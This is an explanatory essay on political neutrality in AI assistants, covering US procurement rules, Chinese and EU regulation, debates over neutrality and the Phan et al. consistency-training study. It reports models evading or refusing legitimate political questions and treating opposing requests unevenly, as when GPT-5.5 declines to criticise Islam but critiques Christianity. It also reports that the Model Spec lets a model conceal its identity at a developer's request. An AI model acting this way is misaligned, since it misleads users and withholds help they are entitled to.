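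Critics of the order disagree about whether the danger is too much enforcement or too little. Hickok wants more independent testing and real penalties. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, worries that officials could use vague terms to exclude content they dislike. She says in *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) that "ideological content could mean very different things to different people". Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks that even the final GSA clause leaves some room for an official to pressure a vendor, though much less than the drafts did. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar, sees GSA's retreat as a sign of "how unworkable this requirement is both technically and contractually".

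### The free speech question

The First Amendment limits the government's power to control private speech, but the government has much more freedom when it decides what to buy. An agency buying a chatbot for its staff can presumably specify how the chatbot should answer, just as it can specify the contents of a training manual.

Trump's order covers how a model was developed, and companies usually sell the government the same underlying model they sell to everyone else. The government's preferences will therefore also affect what the public reads if a vendor has to retrain the model to comply, but they needn't if a separate system prompt is enough. In 2013 the Supreme Court ruled that the government may not use funding conditions to control a recipient's speech outside the funded programme. A vendor could argue that this rule applies to retraining a public model, and the government could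 reply that vendors don't have to sell to it.

The government would find it harder to justify regulating public chatbots directly. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that a state can't interfere with private platforms' editorial choices just to achieve a better balance of views. It is less clear whether a chatbot's answers count as anyone's speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech.

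The Anthropic case is the best recent indication of the limits on government action. In August 2026 Judge Rita Lin wrote that the Pentagon was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice", but FedScoop reports that she found the wider measures unlawful retaliation under the First Amendment. By that reasoning, an agency could pass over a model because of its answers but couldn't punish the developer across the government for criticising its policies. This is one district judge's ruling on a different dispute. A week later the Pentagon's Emil Michael said the company was still designated a supply chain risk, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026).

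### Did companies change their models in response?

OpenAI published its bias test in October 2025 and Anthropic published its test in November, both within four months of the order. The timing suggests that the tests may be connected to the order. Companies can now offer such results to agencies as evidence of compliance.

But much of the relevant work preceded the order, including Anthropic's character training, OpenAI's rules on objectivity, Meta's promise of a more balanced Llama and xAI's July changes to Grok. Trump had been president since January, and companies may have been responding to him, to conservative customers or to the embarrassment over Gemini. No major developer is known to have said it changed its model's answers because of the order.

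The models show little sign of a general shift. Brookings found that only Grok had moved noticeably on political quizzes as politics in Washington changed. In June 2026, the Washington Post still found that OpenAI's model gave mostly one-sided, left-leaning answers. The order may have influenced what companies publish more than what their models write.

AI developers may also have influenced the government's guidance. OMB's memorandum gives "testing prompt pairs for politically-oriented topics" as an example of a bias test that vendors could submit, and it appeared a month after Anthropic published a test of that kind. The timing could be a coincidence, since researchers had used paired prompts for years.

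Researchers could get better evidence by comparing the government and public versions of a company's assistant on the same date. A difference would show that the company was adapting to the government, though it might not show which demand caused the difference.

### State officials

In July 2025 Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, demanded documents from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta because chatbots had ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. Microsoft's Copilot had reportedly declined to rank anyone. Bailey suggested that the answers might be deceptive under consumer protection law. That theory is weak, because a ranking of presidents is an opinion and the user had asked for it.

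State laws mostly address bias other than political bias. Texas bans developing or deploying an AI system with the sole intent of impairing someone's constitutional rights. That intent would be very hard to prove from a slanted answer. Colorado passed a law in 2024 against discrimination by AI in decisions such as hiring and lending. Trump argued in a separate order in December 2025 that Colorado's law could force models to produce false results. He also told federal officials to look for ways to override state laws that require changes to truthful outputs.

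### China and the European Union

China's rules for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values". The rules prohibit content that incites subversion of state power, undermines national unity or harms the country's image. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities.

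A Chinese technical standard from 2024 sets out how companies should check their models. They need a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering political and other risks, and at least 90% of a sample of the answers must be acceptable. They also need at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second, which includes questions about China's political system and history. A company therefore can't comply by making its model refuse all political questions, and has to train it to give acceptable answers. This makes deliberate training a more plausible explanation for replies such as DeepSeek's on the Uyghurs, though the Chinese text in its training data could still have contributed.

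Trump's order and the Chinese rules both name disfavoured ideas, but an American company can ignore the order if it doesn't want federal contracts. A Chinese company that ignores the rules can be barred from offering its assistant to the public.

The European Union regulates AI assistants without dictating their political positions. Its AI Act requires companies to tell people when they are talking to a machine, unless this is obvious, and bans manipulative techniques that cause significant harm. It classes systems intended to influence elections or voting behaviour as high-risk, which makes them subject to requirements for testing, documentation and human oversight. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these requirements, in some cases until December 2027. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms and search engines to assess and reduce risks to elections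 and public debate.

A general-purpose assistant does not clearly fit the high-risk category, because its developer may not intend it to influence votes even if people ask it how to vote. Before the Dutch election of October 2025, the Netherlands' data protection authority tested four chatbots as voting advisers. In more than half of the tests, the chatbots recommended one of the same two parties, one far-right and one left-wing, whatever the invented voter's views. The authority warned people not to use chatbots for voting advice.

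## Can an assistant be neutral, and what does neutrality cost?

An assistant can't be neutral in every sense at once, but it can treat opposing sides much more evenly than most models do now. The drawbacks depend on how it tries to be neutral. An assistant that refuses to answer political questions is less useful, and one that always presents two sides will sometimes mislead people about the evidence.

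### Why full neutrality is impossible

*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) defines neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others, and argues that no assistant can fully achieve it. An assistant asked whether the minimum wage should rise, for example, has to decide whether to discuss poverty, jobs or the costs of small firms, and in what order. It has to choose between terms such as "living wage" and "government mandate". It also has to decide whether to include the view that the minimum wage should be abolished, and any view it leaves out will look less reasonable.

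Aiming for the middle doesn't make an assistant neutral, because moderate views are political too, and the middle moves. Suppose one party wants a minimum wage of $7 and the other wants $15, so the midpoint is $11. If the second party raises its demand to $19, the midpoint becomes $13, although nobody has learned anything new about wages. Either party can therefore pull an assistant that follows the midpoint toward its own side by making a more extreme demand.

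Refusing to discuss a topic isn't neutral, as OpenAI argues in its rule that no topic is off limits. Even the wish to be neutral rests on values such as tolerance and civility. Someone who believes that abortion kills children has a reason to reject a format that presents that belief as one reasonable opinion among several.

Fisher and colleagues add that even if a company achieved full neutrality, nobody could confirm it. Outsiders can't see a developer's intentions, and the effects of millions of answers are too uncertain to trace. A model's wording also varies at random, so a model that is neutral on average can still give a particular user a slanted reply.

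### Why partial neutrality is still worth having

The usual reply comes from the philosopher Joseph Raz, who wrote in 1986 that neutrality "can be a matter of degree". An assistant that writes equally good essays for both parties is more neutral than one that refuses to write for one of them, even if neither assistant is perfectly neutral.

*Embracing Contradiction* (2025) applies to AI the philosopher John Rawls's distinction between neutrality of procedure, aim and effect. Rawls thought neutrality of effect was impossible because any serious institution makes some ways of life more popular than others. Similarly, an assistant that accurately reports research on rent control will raise or lower support for the policy. But the assistant's maker can still aim not to help either side and apply the same rules to opposing requests.

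The argument that neutrality is impossible is therefore strong against neutrality of effect but much weaker against equal treatment. Equal treatment may even be easier for a model than for a person. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer can compare a model's separate replies to opposing requests and train it directly to make them consistent.

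Fisher and colleagues think neutrality is worth pursuing because it respects people's freedom to make up their own minds, and because reasonable people disagree about which view is best. They also list reasons for caution. Some users want an assistant with opinions, and companies have free speech rights. Sources on two sides of a dispute may also differ in quality, so an assistant that gives both sides equal space may have to use worse sources.

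They describe eight ways to approximate neutrality and rate each on usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and user control. None meets all five criteria. Answering everyone the same way comes closest, failing only on user control. The researchers based these ratings on their own judgement, not on measurements.

### When balance becomes false balance

The question "Is climate change caused by human activity?" has a factual answer, even though it sounds political. Fisher and colleagues give it as an example of a question that a fixed decision procedure would struggle to classify. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews the research for governments, concluded in 2021 that human influence has unequivocally warmed the planet. Its best estimate was that people had caused about 1.07°C of warming by the 2010s, compared with observed warming of about 1.06°C. Changes in the sun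 and volcanoes had contributed between −0.1°C and +0.1°C.

A reply about the cause of recent warming might have one paragraph on greenhouse gases, one on natural cycles, and a closing line about a continuing debate. The statements about natural cycles could all be true, since the climate did change before people existed and the sun's output does vary. But the reader would still wrongly conclude that the cause is in doubt. A better reply would name human activity as the cause and say how large the natural effects are. It could also explain how scientists tell them apart. For example, the upper atmosphere has cooled while the surface has warmed, which greenhouse gases would cause but a brighter sun would not.

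Balance is appropriate for other questions about climate change. Scientists are less sure how much warming a doubling of carbon dioxide would cause, so the assistant should give the panel's likely range of 2.5°C to 4°C. Whether to tax carbon and how much people today should give up for people in 2100 are questions about values, so the assistant should explain several positions.

Some people will see the accurate answer, that humans cause most global warming, as left-wing, since roughly three in ten Americans say in surveys that the warming is mostly natural. A company could please more of them with a vaguer answer, but that answer would misinform everyone who asks.

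Hall argues in *AI's Political Architecture* that neutrality and truth are different goals and that the hard part is getting models to follow the right one for each question. He proposes that companies document when a model stays neutral and when it asserts a conclusion, and that outsiders check whether this explanation is clear. He doesn't want experts to impose a single view of what counts as settled.

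Older models sometimes offered balance where a direct answer was needed. Fisher and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 48 questions that they thought should get direct answers, based on the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. It offered several perspectives on 69% of them and avoided another 17%. GPT-4o presented several viewpoints in 82% of its replies to sincere questions about political conspiracy theories, and the researchers counted that as the right behaviour. I agree if the user asked for the arguments on each side and the reply also makes clear that the theory is false, but a reply that doesn't make this clear is false balance.

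### Six designs compared

| Design | Gain in perceived fairness | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Decline to answer | Neither side hears the other's case | Users go without facts they need |
| Summarise each side | Both sides find their own view | False balance, and long answers |
| Follow the evidence to a conclusion | Both sides get the same facts | The company may be wrong about what is settled |
| State an opinion when asked | Users can see the lean and discount it | One opinion reaches a huge audience |
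| Match the user's views | Each user feels understood | Different facts for different users, and more polarisation |
| Offer openly partisan assistants | Every side has its own | Users may never hear the other side |

Declining to answer looks safest to a company, but it is fair only if the assistant does so evenly across political views. It can also harm people, such as members of a minority who want to know their legal rights. A partial refusal, in which the assistant answers a related question instead, can also introduce a slant. Fisher and colleagues imagine a user who asks what share of a budget should go to schools. If the assistant only mentions that the current share is 30%, the user may take that as an endorsement of the figure.

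Balanced summaries have the best supporting evidence, since Stray and colleagues found that both sides rated them as fair. However, they are less useful to a user who wants a decision, and someone still has to choose which views count as reasonable.

An assistant that follows the evidence is more useful on factual questions, but it spreads its maker's mistakes widely. Facebook ran a similar risk in February 2021, when it began removing posts that said covid-19 was man-made. It stopped that May, when the origin of the virus had become a more open question. An assistant can reduce this risk by saying how sure scientists are and why, which also lets the user disagree.

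Users can allow for an assistant's bias more easily when it states its opinion on request than when the bias is hidden in the choice of arguments. But in the experiments on persuasion, people who recognised a model's bias often moved towards its position anyway. It is also unclear what opinion the assistant would state, because a model's political choices can change with the wording of the question.

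Fisher and colleagues call matching the user's views "reflective neutrality", after the way therapists repeat a patient's thoughts back to them. The company behind the assistant takes no side overall, and Stray and colleagues found that people like such replies best. But this is a very loose use of the word "neutrality". If the matching extends to facts, a conservative and a liberal who ask about immigrants and prison will get different figures without knowing it.

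The case for partisan assistants rests on the idea of a marketplace of ideas, in which competition exposes weak arguments. America has tried both partisan competition and compulsory balance in its news media, and both have had drawbacks. Hall cites research finding that in 1870 almost 90% of the urban daily papers that covered politics advertised a link to a party. From 1949 to 1987, the government's Fairness Doctrine required broadcasters to present contrasting views on controversial issues, and critics complained that many stations avoided such issues altogether.

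A market of assistants with different political leanings would work only if people knew how each one leaned and sometimes used more than one. Fisher and colleagues suggest a "political nutrition label" that would show a model's leanings on several dimensions, with separate versions for different countries. Such a market barely exists today because most models lean the same way. No study has followed users long enough to show whether partisan assistants would make them more polarised.

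Companies can combine these designs. In the most defensible combination, it seems, the assistant states settled facts, summarises each side's view on questions of value, and argues for one side only when the user asks. OpenAI and Anthropic say they want something close to this. The approach depends on the model identifying the kind of question correctly, and it does not ensure that the model treats both sides equally well.

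### Training a model to be consistent

Phan and colleagues, most of them at the Center for AI Safety, worked on that last problem. They looked for what they call covert political bias, in which a model treats matching topics from the left and the right differently without openly taking a side. By their definition, a strong opinion isn't necessarily a bias. For example, someone who hates cats isn't biased against them if they hate all animals equally.

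One list has 38 techniques that can tilt an answer. For example, a model might hedge only the facts that are awkward for one side, or write that one politician "noted" something while another "claimed" it. Order also matters, since "His speech was well received but included controversial claims" leaves a worse impression than the same facts in reverse.

In the main example, GPT-5.5 received the same request twice, once to criticise Islam and once to criticise Christianity. For Islam, it declined to make a "blanket attack on Islam or any religion" and offered a few criticisms of governments, movements and interpretations. For Christianity, it wrote a critique under ten headings that blamed the religion itself much more directly. Defending the difference on the grounds that Muslims are a minority in Western countries would be a political judgement, and it would contradict the model's stated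 reason, which applied to any religion.

The researchers' test detects uneven treatment in the text. It doesn't show that anyone intended it or that readers changed their minds, so the researchers go too far in calling all this manipulation.

The test uses 50 pairs of topics, such as socialism and capitalism, or gun control and Second Amendment rights. For each topic, the model receives requests in five wordings to describe or argue how good, bad, right or wrong it is, which makes 1,000 pairs of requests. A grader model then gives two scores. Sentiment consistency measures whether the two replies use similar framing and tone. Helpfulness consistency measures whether each reply does what the user asked.

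The second score, helpfulness, is included because a model can look balanced by being equally vague about everything. Claude 3 Opus, from 2024, had the highest sentiment consistency of the Claude models tested, at 48.6%, but scored only 24.4% for helpfulness.

The training had five steps:

1. A language model went through about 1,000 topics that Wikipedia lists as controversial and kept about 500 with a clear divide between left and right.
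2. The researchers prepared 500 requests to explain how good or bad a position, policy or person from one side is.
3. They prepared another 500 requests of the form "Tell me about" a topic. For each of these, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote one reply with a hidden left-wing spin and one with a hidden right-wing spin, under instructions not to make false claims.
4. Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model from Alibaba, answered the requests, and Gemini scored its replies. On the first set, full help earned up to 2 points and a refusal cost 4. On the second set, Gemini judged where the reply fell between the two slanted ones and how useful it was.
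5. The researchers used these points as the reward in reinforcement learning.

For the second set, the researchers multiplied each reply's balance score by its usefulness score, so a useless reply scored zero no matter how balanced it was.

| Reply | Balance | Usefulness | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced and substantial | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Slightly slanted but substantial | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Balanced but evasive | 4 | 1 | 4 |
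| Strongly slanted but substantial | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Unusable | Any | 0 | 0 |

An evasive reply still earns slightly more than a strongly slanted one, but the model does far better by being both balanced and useful.

### What the training achieved

| Model | Sentiment consistency | Helpfulness consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% |
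| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% | 64.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 with Anthropic's even-handedness prompt | 50.8% | 52.4% |

The trained model beat every leading model tested, but unlike them, it had been trained on similar requests. GPT-5.5 did the grading, and three other graders also ranked the trained model first on average. One of them, DeepSeek's model, gave it only 45.2% for sentiment consistency, and even a score of 61.5% leaves plenty of uneven treatment.

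In the last row, Anthropic's system prompt made Claude's framing more even but made Claude less helpful by about the same amount. Phan and colleagues conclude that training can improve both evenness and helpfulness at once. But part of Claude's loss comes from how they define helpfulness, since their grader counts hedging and presenting both sides as faults when the user asked for one side. Many people would be glad for an assistant to mention some of immigration's benefits even when asked to explain how bad it is.

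Results on other tests are more convincing. On Anthropic's test of even-handedness, which uses quite different requests, the model's score rose from 82% to 98% after training. Another test estimates how many lives from one group a model would trade for lives from another. The model's exchange rates between white people and other racial groups differed from equal value by a factor of about 38 on average before training, and about three afterwards. When it had to choose between policies, the model moved from −8.1 to −5.0 on a scale where Joe Biden is at −9.4 and Mitt Romney is at +9.5, which is closer to the center but still on the Democratic side.

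The researchers say that the training preserved overall helpfulness. Their helpfulness score covers political requests, so it can't show whether the model became worse at maths or coding. Neither score directly measures whether the claims in a reply are true. The instruction to avoid false claims in both slanted replies should help on a subject like climate change, because the midpoint between two accurate replies should also attribute it to human activity. But a model could also learn that the midpoint is always a safe answer.

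The choice of pairs raises the problem of the midpoint again. Pairing Barack Obama with Ronald Reagan seems fair, but the list also pairs Hasan Piker, a left-wing streamer, with Nick Fuentes, a white nationalist who has praised Hitler. It pairs systemic racism, an alleged injustice, with rugged individualism, an ideal. Treating such pairs identically would sometimes be a mistake. The researchers accept that the topics are American and Western, and that if Gemini's two slanted replies aren't equally slanted, the trained model will inherit the error. When they tested GPT-5.5 as the writer of those replies, fewer than half of its pairs of replies differed enough to be usable.

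### Who should set the default?

Companies currently decide how their assistants handle contested questions by default. OpenAI explained in March 2026 that any employee can propose a change to its Model Spec and that staff from several departments approve the final text. Most users never change the settings, so they read the answers the default produces.

For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 members of the public in 19 countries each ranked four possible replies to each of five to 20 prompts and explained their choices. Roughly a third of the participants were in the United States. OpenAI also had GPT-5 Thinking rank the same replies according to the Model Spec, which the participants didn't read, and compared the two rankings.

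People agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time. If agreeing means putting two replies in the same order, random guessing would agree 50% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty and objectivity, and disagreement was concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. So the public and the Model Spec seem to agree that an assistant should be objective, but they seem to disagree more about what it should write on politics.

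The 80% figure comes from a comparison with one model's reading of the document, which OpenAI notes was probably influenced by that model's earlier training on human preferences. OpenAI also chose the prompts, and all participants could read English.

The participants were consulted, but they did not have the final say. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad audience. It declined to allow more content tailored to particular people, despite substantial support, because of the risk of mass individual targeting. That was probably the right decision, since people who judge one reply at a time have little reason to think about what happens when a campaign generates a million of them.

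OpenAI has since released CoVal, a dataset meant to show which values lie behind such disagreements, for example when one person wants neutrality and another wants guidance. A single default may not satisfy both. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that their preferences varied substantially more than leading models' replies did.

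Hall would base the default on what the American public perceives as unslanted. That standard has more legitimacy than an executive's preference, but it leaves out users in other countries, and a majority can be wrong about facts. Phan and colleagues mention another option, a citizens' assembly, in which randomly chosen people deliberate before making recommendations. An assembly would suit questions about values, such as which moral positions an assistant should present as reasonable, but evidence should decide factual questions, such as what causes climate change.

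### When a developer switches neutrality off

A user may never see the default, whoever sets it. Many people use these models through other companies' products, where the developer's instructions outrank the user's. In one example from OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec, a developer tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and a user then asks whether it believes in affirmative action. The correct reply begins "No" and calls the policy inherently contradictory. The Model Spec treats a balanced answer as a violation in this case, though the same answer would be correct in ChatGPT.

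OpenAI concedes that the user may not know about the instruction. The rule against lying is also only a default. In another example, a developer has built a bot called Fred on GPT-4 and wants to keep that private, so when a user asks, the model should say it isn't sure. OpenAI wants the model to follow such instructions "without trying to police the truth".

OpenAI's usage policies limit this by forbidding some kinds of deception, and the company can act against a developer's account. In ChatGPT itself, the model must not let third-party customisation introduce biases or omissions that could stop users from forming informed opinions. The October 2026 rewrite kept essentially the same order of authority, so developers can probably still do this.

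Developers can have good reasons to give an assistant a political viewpoint. A debating club may want a bot that argues only one side, and a church or a party may want one that explains its own views. The viewpoint becomes a problem when it is hidden, as it would be if a pressure group put an "independent" voting guide on its website with instructions to favour one side. OpenAI expects developers who restrict users too much to lose out to competitors. That works for restrictions people can see, but users can't leave a product over a slant they haven't noticed. A simple remedy would be to require developers to display any political viewpoint they have given the assistant. The debating club could still use its bot, but the pressure group could no longer present its guide as independent.
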